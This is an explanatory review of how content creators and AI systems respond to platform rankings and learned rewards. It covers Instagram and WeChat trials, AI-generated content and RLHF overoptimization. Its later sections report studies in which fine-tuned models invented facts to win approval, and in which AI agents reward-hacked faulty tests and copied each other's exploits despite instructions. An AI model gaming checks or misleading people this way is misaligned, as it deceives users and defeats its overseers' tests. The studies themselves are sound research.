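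Five of the seven platforms at a workshop summarized by Cunningham and colleagues already used models that predict survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But these models often use engagement as an input, so fake likes could still raise a post's predicted rating.

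Surveys also need good questions. Platforms told the workshop that people rarely give ratings below four out of five, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. People give different answers when asked whether a post makes *them* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Viewers also can't give a video a lower rating for an error they don't notice.

Quality labels from trained raters can catch some of those errors, though creators can look for features that fool the models trained on those labels. Other labels rely on a source's history. Facebook has used measures of how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere and how central it is in the web's network of links. These are harder to manipulate than a headline, but they probably also disadvantage good new publishers.

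Negative feedback is useful but easy to abuse. Facebook found in 2022 that predicting dislikes from signals such as people closing a post increased "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But most feedback controls attract no more than a few percent of users, so a small organized group can have a large effect by reporting or hiding its opponents' posts. Some platforms limit how much each person's reports count, or give less weight to reports from people who seem to abuse them.

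Another option is to reward approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose one post gets 900 likes from the left and 20 from the right, while another gets 200 from each. Ranking by total likes favours the first post, 920 to 400. If the platform instead counts only the likes from whichever side gave fewer, the second post wins, 200 to 20. More likes from the first post's supporters would no longer help it. Its author would have to win over opponents, or buy fake accounts that had behaved like opponents for long enough that the platform classified them that way.

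An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments liked by people with diverse politics tended to be much better than comments that appealed to one side. Twitter found something similar for the notes that users write to correct misleading tweets. It ranks each note by approval across whatever division matters most for that tweet. Diverse approval would work less well as a signal for a specialist post that only one group has any reason to like. It could also reward insults aimed at a third group that both sides dislike.

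All this evidence shows more clearly that the signals track value before creators respond to them than that they still do afterwards. Facebook's 15-day test gave creators little time to adapt, and the long-running feed experiments that platforms described at the workshop measured only effects on viewers. Approval across groups looks promising because an obvious way to fake it takes a lot of resources, but the workshop's summary includes no reports of what creators did once platforms began rewarding such approval.

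### Should the platform keep its score secret?

Keeping the scoring rules secret makes tricks harder to discover, but creators also have more trouble learning how good work is rewarded. Secrecy didn't stop political parties from adapting to Facebook's unpublished point system in 2018. It probably hurts small creators most, because they have too few posts to learn much from trial and error.

Changing the score unpredictably doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the weight on bait in the first worked example is 2 on half the days and −1 on the rest, and creators can't predict which. They respond to the average weight, 0.5, and use 0.5 units of bait. The platform would get the same result by announcing a fixed weight of 0.5, and a better one by announcing −1.

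Keeping secret *which posts* the platform will check can be much more useful. Suppose expert reviewers can measure bait accurately but have time for only a tenth of posts. Bait earns 2 points per unit, so a penalty of 20 points per unit on a random tenth of posts cancels the gain on average, and the creator stops using bait. The platform can publish this rule in full. Random surveys have the same advantage, since a creator may know the question but not who will answer it.

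Earlier research suggested that platforms delay using feedback to discourage gaming, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* finds that this fails to encourage effort, since creators then wait longer for good work to pay off. Frequent changes to the score can also discourage effort. For example, a creator might spend months learning to make better documentaries, and the reward for them might disappear before she finishes. A platform could avoid some of this by keeping its reward for quality steady and changing only how it detects tricks.

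## How have creator-aware rankings done on live platforms?

Meta and Tencent have each tested a ranking that takes creators' responses into account. Meta's trial was on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, and Tencent's was on the Chinese app WeChat. Both companies reported gains, but neither trial showed that creators made better content.

Several of the researchers who had proposed rewarding creators for their lead over rivals also worked on the Instagram trial. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) assume that creators know much less than the earlier rule required. In their model, a creator tries a small change to her work, keeps it if she earns more, and otherwise undoes it.

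### Why creators crowd the middle

In one example, five users are points on a map, with one at the centre and the others one unit to the east, north, west and south. Each of five creators makes a video, which is also a point on the map. A video's value to a user is 2 minus the distance between them, and creators earn in proportion to the value their viewers get. The total value to users is highest, at 10, when each user has a video at their exact location.

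In the simulation, two creators soon settled on the east and north users, while the other three competed for the central user. One of the three eventually drifted to a point between the west and south users, and the other two stayed at the centre. If that creator is exactly halfway, the west and south users get 1.29 each instead of 2, and the total falls to 8.59.

A short calculation shows how creators get stuck. Suppose three creators are at the centre, each user picks from the three best matches, and the feed strongly favours the best match (τ = 0.1 in the exposure formula). One creator then moves a tenth of the way towards the west user.

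| Her earnings from | Centre user | West user | South user | Total | Total if the centre user counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the centre | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| A small step west | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The step loses her money, so she goes back. Moving all the way to the west user would earn her 2, but she never learns this because she only tests small steps. If the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the first step increases her earnings and she keeps going. When Yao and colleagues did this in their simulation, two of the three creators left the centre, one for the west user and one for the south.

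### Finding the users who are badly served

A real platform has no map that shows which users are drawing too many creators. The proposed method sorts users into groups, measures how satisfied each group is, and regularly updates its weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−α × satisfaction)

The platform then rescales the weights to average 1. If α is 0.5 and two groups have satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.3, their weights go from 1 each to 0.88 and 1.12 after one update. The gap keeps widening as long as the second group is less satisfied, up to a limit the platform sets.

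The platform can pay creators more for views from heavily weighted users. If it can't change pay, it can raise the temperature for those users or consider more videos for their feeds. Some creators then get their first views from a neglected group and may find it worth serving.

In simulations with 200 creators who all started close to the largest group's tastes, letting more videos compete worked best, raising satisfaction in every group. Higher pay raised it in small groups but slightly lowered it in large ones. Changing the temperature gave erratic results. Under all three methods, satisfaction levelled off for a while and rose again only once the weights had grown enough to move creators. The proof that the updates improve welfare covers a much simpler case, with very many creators and equally large groups whose tastes have nothing in common.

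### Three weeks on Instagram

Meta tested the version that lets more videos compete. It set up two isolated markets, each with a random 3% of creators and 3% of users, and used the new ranking in one. All of the viewers in that market saw the new ranking, so its creators had a much stronger reason to respond than in an ordinary A/B test.

The method applied only to videos that were at most a few days old and had few views. Reels normally considers such a video for a user only if its predicted relevance is in the top 1%. The trial widened this to the top 5% for groups with a weight just above 1 and, in steps, to the top 90% for the groups with the highest weights. The rules for paying creators stayed the same.

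The trial measured satisfaction by the *like-through rate*, the number of likes divided by the number of times a video appeared in feeds. But the daily update used the *change* in a group's rate compared with the previous two days, so a group gained weight if its rate had just fallen but not if its rate was low and steady. The trial may therefore have missed the users the theory is about, those who had been badly served for longest.

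| Outcome after three weeks | Change |
|---|---|
| Like-through rate | +1.13% |
| Appearances of new videos in feeds | +0.76% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The first three results are statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report significance for the last two. The like-through rate rose by 0.43% in the five largest user groups and by 1.36% in the smallest groups, which made up a similar share of traffic.

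Yao and colleagues conclude that many creators made more content for niche groups. That may be true, but the trial didn't measure it. The new method changed which videos people saw, which could have raised likes and variety even if no creator had changed what they made. The researchers also found that topics with more views had more new videos (a correlation of 0.2), but a topic may get more views because creators post more about it.

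The best hint that creators responded is that activity among the more popular ones was 0.2% lower than in the control market in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second and 0.48% higher in the third. We would expect this pattern if creators adapt slowly, but the three figures come without margins of error, and they measure how many creators were active, not what they made.

Likes are also easy to game. A creator who begs for likes raises the like-through rate. The platform would then wrongly conclude that her viewers were being served better and give them less weight, even if they were still poorly served.

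### Keeping creators on WeChat

Tencent's trial was about creators who quit. *Designing Sustainable Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2025) proposes giving extra views to creators based on their *sensitivity* (how easily a larger audience gets them to produce) and their *contribution* (how much they matter to users overall).

Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports Huang's example of a university with 60 students. Thirty-one prefer a branding course and 29 prefer coding, but a course closes if it has fewer than 30 students. Suppose each student values their preferred course at 1 and the other at 0.2, except for one branding student who values coding at 0.9. If everyone is assigned their first choice, coding closes, the other 29 students have to take branding, and the total value is 36.8. Moving that one branding student to coding keeps both courses open and raises the total to 59.9.

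A few extra views can keep a creator making content. They are wasted on someone who would have continued anyway (low sensitivity), and they do little good if many others make nearly the same content (low contribution).

A creator's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on what users would have seen instead. In *Theory Instead of Experiment (TIE)*, Huang and Zhang (2025) describe a system that Tencent uses to estimate this contribution in clicks. For a sample of users, the system removes one creator's posts, reruns the recommender and predicts how many clicks the platform would lose. The researchers checked these predictions against 168 experiments, each of which hid a group of creators from more than nine million users for a day. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97.

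Adding up a creator's clicks gave much worse estimates. Hiding creators who received 10% of all clicks would have reduced total clicks by only about 2.3%, because users would have clicked on other things. In six experiments, Tencent hid creators whom the system had rated in the bottom tenth, and total clicks went up.

The estimates are less useful for deciding whom to keep. The correlation between a creator's estimated value in one week and the next was only 0.016, so a creator with a high estimate this week may have a low one next week. Averages over several months might be steadier. The system also assumes that other creators don't react when one disappears. Huang and Zhang found no significant change in how much the others posted during the experiments, but creators are unlikely to notice that some rivals are missing from some users' feeds for a day. And because the system measures value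 in clicks, a clickbait creator with no close substitutes counts as valuable.

Huang and Zhang's trial of the ranking itself lasted two weeks and involved more than 25,000 creators. Cambridge Day, which interviewed Huang, reports that the new algorithm scored 46% higher than WeChat's existing one on the company's "net user benefit" measure and made creators 2.6% more likely to keep producing. Tencent then adopted the new algorithm.

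The 46% figure is hard to interpret. Net user benefit weighs what users lose now by being shown their second choice against what they gain later if valuable creators stay. Nobody can observe much of that later gain in two weeks, so the measure must rely heavily on a forecast. The algorithm was built to make this same trade-off, so we would expect it to beat a ranking that wasn't. The newspaper also gives no baseline, so the absolute improvement could be tiny.

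The 2.6% figure is better evidence because it measures something creators did. But it only measures retention, and the reported figures don't show whether creators changed their content or whether the ones who stayed were the valuable ones. A ranking could keep more people posting just by giving everyone a few views.

Huang spent two years as a research intern at Tencent, and four of the Instagram paper's ten authors worked at Meta. Researchers can hardly run such trials without a company's help, but the company decides which results they can publish. A ranking that failed would probably never have become a paper.

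### More videos or better matches?

Both trials gave up some precision in matching to keep creators active. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model this choice directly. Each creator sticks to one speciality and decides only how much to make. A user's attention goes to creator *i* in proportion to

x_i × exp(w_i/τ)

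where x_i is the creator's output, w_i is how much the user likes their work and τ is the temperature. The model always has exactly one equilibrium.

Suppose there are two creators and two users, and each user likes one creator's work (w = 1) and gets nothing from the other's (w = 0). Making x videos costs a creator x²/2.

| Temperature | Satisfaction per user | Output per creator |
|---|---|---|
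| Very high (random feed) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

When matching is precise, a creator gains little from another video, because her fan will see her work even if she makes few videos and the other user will hardly see it however many she makes. In a random feed, every extra video takes attention from her rival, so both creators make more.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they experimented with hiding popular creators, as viewing fell and uploading rose. Yao and colleagues say they also have evidence from Instagram that creators produce more when they get more traffic, and that sending more traffic to popular creators can discourage smaller ones. A non-disclosure agreement covers the details, so outsiders can't check how large these effects are.

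The trade-off is only a problem if users need the extra videos. Satisfaction in the model depends on how well videos match users' tastes, and it stays the same if every creator doubles their output. The welfare measure includes total output as a separate term, with a weight chosen by the platform, on the grounds that people want new things to watch. This is reasonable for a small platform running out of material, but much less convincing for one with far more videos than anyone could watch, where the extra output in a random feed may just be creators crowding each other out.

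The model also leaves out creators' choice of subject. In Hron and colleagues' model, where creators choose what to make but not how much, a higher temperature (more exploration) pushed them towards content for the average user. A platform that explores more could therefore end up with more videos but less variety.

### A trial that could catch gaming

Suppose Instagram repeated its trial for six months and creators in the test market learned to make videos that attract likes but disappoint viewers. The like-through rate would rise, making the trial look even more successful. To catch this, Instagram would need a measure of value that the ranking doesn't use, such as a survey of randomly chosen viewers, a week after they watched a video, on whether it was worth their time.

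It also needs to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the new content. It could do this by showing the control market's videos to a fresh group of users under the new ranking. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Videos from | Ranking | Likes per 100 views | Viewers' rating a week later (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control market | Old | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Control market | New | 5.2 | 3.7 |
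| Test market | New | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The published trial compared only the conditions in the first and last rows, and only on measures like the one in the third column. In this table, that comparison would show a 12% rise in likes. The last column shows that users gained 0.2 points from the new ranking when the videos stayed the same, then lost 0.3 points because creators adapted.

Reviewers could confirm that creators were responsible by rating videos for misleading titles, padding and accuracy, without knowing which market or month each video came from. They should sample creators at random, regardless of audience, because a sample of watched videos would mix changes in what creators made with changes in what people were shown. One video from each of about 1,600 creators per market would usually be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effort for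 a company that can isolate 3% of Instagram.

Isolating the markets is the hardest part. Creators copy each other, so a fad that started by chance in one market could look like an effect of the ranking, and the platform would need several markets for each version. Communities that speak different languages might serve as these markets, since they already share few creators. The platform should also keep measuring after it switches the new ranking off, to see whether creators go back to what they made before.

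In some of the markets, the platform should tell creators exactly what the new ranking rewards. Creators have little chance to find a ranking's weak points during an unannounced trial of two or three weeks, but they have years to do so once it is permanent.

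## What happens when AI systems make the content?

Human creators adapt slowly because each video takes work and they need many videos to learn what viewers like. Generative AI removes much of that delay. A creator can make a hundred versions of a post for almost nothing, retrain the AI on the ones that did well, and copy a rival's hit the same day. AI has clearly increased the volume of content on at least one large platform, but the evidence that competing for attention makes AI content more misleading comes mostly from simulations.

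### What cheap variants do

By the earlier calculation, a human creator could need decades to learn which of two styles draws more views. An AI system could write the required 800 or so posts in an afternoon. The posts would still need viewers, so viewers' attention, rather than the labour of writing, would limit how fast the system learns.

Trying many versions of a post can add bait even if nobody intends it. Suppose an AI system writes versions that average one unit of quality (q) and one of bait (b). Quality and bait vary independently across versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. As in the first worked example, engagement is q + 2b and value to the user is q − b. The creator tests every version and keeps the one with the most engagement.

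| Versions tried | Quality | Bait | Engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 3.69 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.45 | 4.12 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 4.45 | −0.29 |

Bait rises twice as much as quality because each unit of bait adds twice as much engagement. The engagement gains shrink as the number of versions grows, and going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds only about half as much as going from one to ten.

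### More videos that people like less

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. In early 2024, the platform gave creators in its Local Life channel a tool for making videos with AI. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of the channel's content.

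The researchers matched 2,497 creators who started using the tool in March 2025 with similar creators who didn't use it. Over the next two months, the AI users typically uploaded about four more videos but got roughly the same total views. Viewers liked the AI videos less. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, they watched AI videos past the platform's minimum time 7.6 percentage points less often and finished them 2.7 percentage points less often.

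If AI videos take little effort to make, creators can benefit from making more videos that users like less, but users then get a feed with more videos they don't want. Yao and colleagues' model of creators' output suggests that the benefit to creators depends on how precisely the feed matches videos to users, which the model sets with a temperature. Lower temperatures mean more precise matching. If users like a creator's work 0.2 less than a rival's, she needs 1.5 times as many videos to keep up at a temperature of 0.5, and 7.4 times as many at 0.1.

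The platform's ranking gave AI videos less exposure than matched human videos, and when AI uploads rose, the typical exposure of new AI videos fell over the following days. As AI uploads grew, viewers' average engagement stayed about the same. A ranking based on engagement could reduce the exposure of AI videos without identifying which videos were AI-made. An algorithm that relied on feedback from the whole population showed less AI content than one that relied on each user's own feedback.

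These comparisons aren't experiments, because creators chose whether to use AI. Those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the matching didn't account for. The study also measures what people watched, not whether they found it worthwhile. Four of its ten authors work at Kuaishou, a short-video company.

AI generation could also change which subjects creators cover. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a creator who can either make something to her own taste, at a cost, or post whatever a free AI system happens to produce. Suppose 80% of users and creators prefer mainstream content, 20% prefer a niche, and 95% of the AI's output is mainstream. Making an item manually costs 0.5. Each item earns √(share of users who prefer its type ÷ that type's share of all content), so a type earns more when it is scarce relative to its audience.

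Niche content makes up 20% of the total when everyone works by hand. Once AI is available, only about a quarter of the niche creators keep working by hand, and niche content falls to 9%. Total engagement drops by just over 1%, which a platform might not notice, but engagement with niche content drops by almost a third. Chaimanowong shows that a platform can counter this distortion by paying some creators extra, even if it can't tell which posts are AI-made.

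### AI-written titles

AI can also help creators present work they made themselves. In August 2023, a short-video platform in Asia gave about a million randomly chosen users two weeks' access to an AI tool that suggested titles based on frames from their videos. Creators could edit the suggestions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, report that access to the tool increased "valid" watches (generally those of at least seven seconds) by 1.6% and viewing time by 0.9%. When creators used the suggested titles, the increases were 7.1% and 4.1%.

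In this case, AI seems to have raised engagement by helping videos reach interested viewers. The recommender used titles to infer what a video was about, and before the experiment only 61% of videos had one. Access to the tool raised the chance that a video had a title by 41%. The platform's predictions of who would like, share or follow were also more accurate for the group with access. The titles probably didn't work by attracting viewers directly, because they appeared only in small type in a corner of the screen.

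The AI titles were worse than the ones people wrote. For videos that would otherwise have had a human title, access to the tool reduced valid watches by 38%. AI titles that creators heavily rewrote did best, though creators who do that much rewriting may also make better videos. The 1.6% gain may overstate the benefit of giving everyone the tool, because videos in the two groups competed for the same viewers.

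### Training AI on what an audience prefers

The platform had trained its title writer on titles that matched their videos well. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on an audience's approval instead, and found that the models usually became more persuasive and less honest.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of American candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Each of the three settings had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

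The audience was also a language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages based on the same source, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two messages and learns to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts. Unlike votes, these thoughts can show which part of a message worked.

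To measure harm, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o, answer a fixed question about each message. For sales, it checked whether the pitch might count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the source. Other questions looked for populist phrases such as "take back" in speeches and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts. These are the results for text feedback:

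| Setting and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches or invented numbers | Populist language or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
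| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The best-known result, in the fifth row, is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that the audience chose the trained model's post over the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points more than an even split. It doesn't measure likes or clicks on a real platform. The 188.6% is the increase in the share of posts with invented numbers, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That rise is too large to attribute to a few unlucky posts, but 95% of the trained model's posts still contained no invented numbers. Llama invented numbers less often after training, though its rate before training was higher than the trained Qwen's.

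The other headline figures need more care because they combine results from different training methods or models. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the harm from the other. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Llama trained with text feedback shows a 4.9-point gain in votes alongside 26.2% more invented numbers and 8.5% more populist language, so the general conclusion about elections still holds.

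El and Zou repeated all their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive, and misleading pitches and populist language became more common. But on average, invented numbers in speeches did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

With this second audience, the trained Qwen again put invented numbers in 4.79% of its social media posts, but the increase was 77% instead of 189% because the untrained model's rate was 2.70% instead of 1.66%. The change of audience can't have affected the untrained model, so the difference between its two rates is probably mostly chance. When the starting rate is this low, a difference of about ten posts can more than halve the percentage increase.

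The measure of disinformation is narrow too. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The measure counts this as disinformation, but it would miss a post that gave the right number and blamed the wrong people, or one that left out something important. Omissions are how Serra-Garcia's freelance writers became less accurate when she paid them for attention.

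It is also unclear how well the simulated audience represents people. El and Zou tested this only for sales, where 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that real audiences would reward invented numbers on social media, where other users can point out mistakes. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication.

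Their experiments did not test the "race to the bottom" they warn of, because each model trained for a single round on its own messages and no rival adapted to it. The experiments do show that a model trained only on approval can learn to mislead, even when told to be truthful. How far this would go over many rounds is unknown.

### When copying is nearly free

The students in Nachimovsky and colleagues' ranking competitions gradually copied earlier winners, but AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can copy within minutes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads among AI agents in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

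The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. They were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Any agent whose code passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. Such cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is measured.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still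 cheated. The agents seem to have learned both that cheating was acceptable and how to do it, and a rejection removes only the belief that it was acceptable.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

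Creators on a platform would probably copy tricks less readily than the agents in Vaid's task, because good videos do find viewers, whereas honest work could never pass in that task. The cheating also didn't always last, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

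Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find an exploit themselves. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through a shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

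Creators who use the same few AI models might also react to a new reward in the same way and at the same time. In the earlier example with pranks and tutorials, this kind of reaction prevented retraining from settling.

Creators can copy good work as well as tricks, which may discourage them from doing good work themselves. If a rival's AI can rewrite a carefully researched video the same day, the research gives its author little advantage. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators whose effort also improves their rivals' content. It shows that there may be no equilibrium if the best item gets all the attention, or if attention is divided in proportion to quality.

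Their remedy is to give each creator a fixed maximum share of attention, multiplied by the quality of her own work. A creator with a maximum of 50% and a quality of 0.8 gets 40% of the attention, however good her rivals are. The platform withholds the rest. This always produces an equilibrium, but the platform must measure quality correctly. Ohayon and colleagues also assume that other people's effort never makes a creator's own effort less productive. That assumption is more realistic for a creator who builds on others' research than for one who just copies it.

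### Competing to appear in AI answers

AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity also stand between publishers and readers. They read web pages, write an answer and cite a few sources. An industry called *generative engine optimization* now advises publishers on how to get cited.

Much of the advice seems to be wrong. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website. Websites that engines cite often for other reasons also tend to use these blocks, so a publisher who copies successful sites would wrongly conclude that the blocks earn citations.

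Pages got more citations if their text closely matched the questions people asked. But the properties of a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while 32% depended on which pages its search retrieved. Publishers can't see those searches, which the model rewrites for every answer.

Optimization can also help one publisher without helping publishers as a group. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies and traces the industry's promise of "up to 40%" more visibility to an experiment that gave a model five pages and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. The five shares add up to 100%, so the other four pages lost what the rewritten page gained. In a later benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject helped significantly, and the gains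 shrank as more publishers used the same method. Another study included the search step and found that rewriting the main text of pages reduced their final citations by 6%, because the search retrieved them less often.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that cites the pages closest to its answer. The answer itself depends on the pages, a complication that ordinary rankings don't have. Suppose content is a point on a line and the answer is halfway between the model's own position, 0.5, and the average of two pages at 0.2 and 0.6. The answer is then 0.45. If the second publisher moves to exactly 0.45, the answer shifts to about 0.41, so she has to move again to match it.

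If the closest page gets all the credit, there may be no equilibrium. Of the rules Dekel and colleagues analyse, only a narrow family, in which credit changes linearly with distance, guarantees that publishers settle into one. In simulations, the stable rules were sometimes much worse for welfare than the unstable ones.

### What platforms have done about it

Mass-produced AI content can bring in a lot of money. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey by Kapwing, a video-editing company, which found that more than a fifth of the videos YouTube showed to new viewers were "AI slop", low-quality AI content made to collect views. Among 15,000 of the most popular channels, Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI videos. Together they had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

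YouTube allows AI videos but has restricted which ones it pays for. By June 2026 it had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify slop (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). In July it listed three kinds of content that can stop a channel from earning advertising money: repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, 2026, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*). YouTube said it was clarifying its existing rules rather than changing them (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*).

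In December YouTube went further by deciding to stop paying for AI-generated music, saying it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). The music service Tidal had banned AI music a week earlier, according to Kotzer (2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). Facebook moved to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content in the same month.

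The July rules mostly concern a video's faults, while the music rule concerns how it was made. How a video was made is a poor proxy for its value. AI-written titles helped viewers find videos, and plenty of people make repetitive videos without AI. Constantin reports that human creators who never show their faces say YouTube's crackdown penalizes them too. A rule against AI also gives creators a reason to hide that they use it. Chaimanowong notes that detectors often fail on output from unfamiliar models, and that a screenshot can remove some of the labels that AI companies attach.

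YouTube can also keep recommending a video after it stops paying for it, so the rules give creators who want influence or earn money elsewhere little reason to change. Reports on the rules include no figures on whether creators have since made fewer or better AI videos. The clearest measured response to AI content is still the fall in exposure on the Chinese platform, which came from its ranking rather than from a rule about AI. YouTube could test its new music policy with blind ratings like those suggested earlier for Instagram, comparing new AI music with other AI videos before and after the change.

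## What carries over from creators to training AI on learned rewards?

Companies train chatbots on predictions of what people will like, much as recommenders rank posts by predicted engagement. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and engineers train the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. This can raise the score while making the answers worse, just as creators can raise predicted engagement by adding bait that makes their posts worse. But a chatbot in training doesn't need to earn a living and usually has no competitors, so creators are only a partial guide to how training will affect it.

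### Training against a reward model

An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r. They usually assume that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original chatbot. They measure this movement by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if both versions give every answer with the same probability. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the chatbot unchanged. It takes n answers from the chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score.

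| On a platform | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| Clicks, replies and watch time | People's choices between answers |
| Model that predicts engagement | Reward model |
| Creators | Chatbot in training |
| Exposure and pay | Reward, which changes the chatbot's parameters |
| Value to users | How good the answers really are |
| Retraining on new posts | Retraining on comparisons of new answers |

The match is loosest for creators. Pay gives a creator a reason to change, while the reward changes the chatbot directly.

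Reward models can fail in the same two ways as recommenders. A reward model can mispredict people's choices, especially between kinds of answer that the original chatbot rarely wrote. It can also predict their choices perfectly when those choices are a bad guide to which answer is better, for example because people prefer flattery.

### Higher scores, worse answers

The classic measurements of the first failure come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized chatbots against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, which they called *overoptimization*. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

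gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline begins. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for instance, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 points, the best of 100 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 only 0.66.

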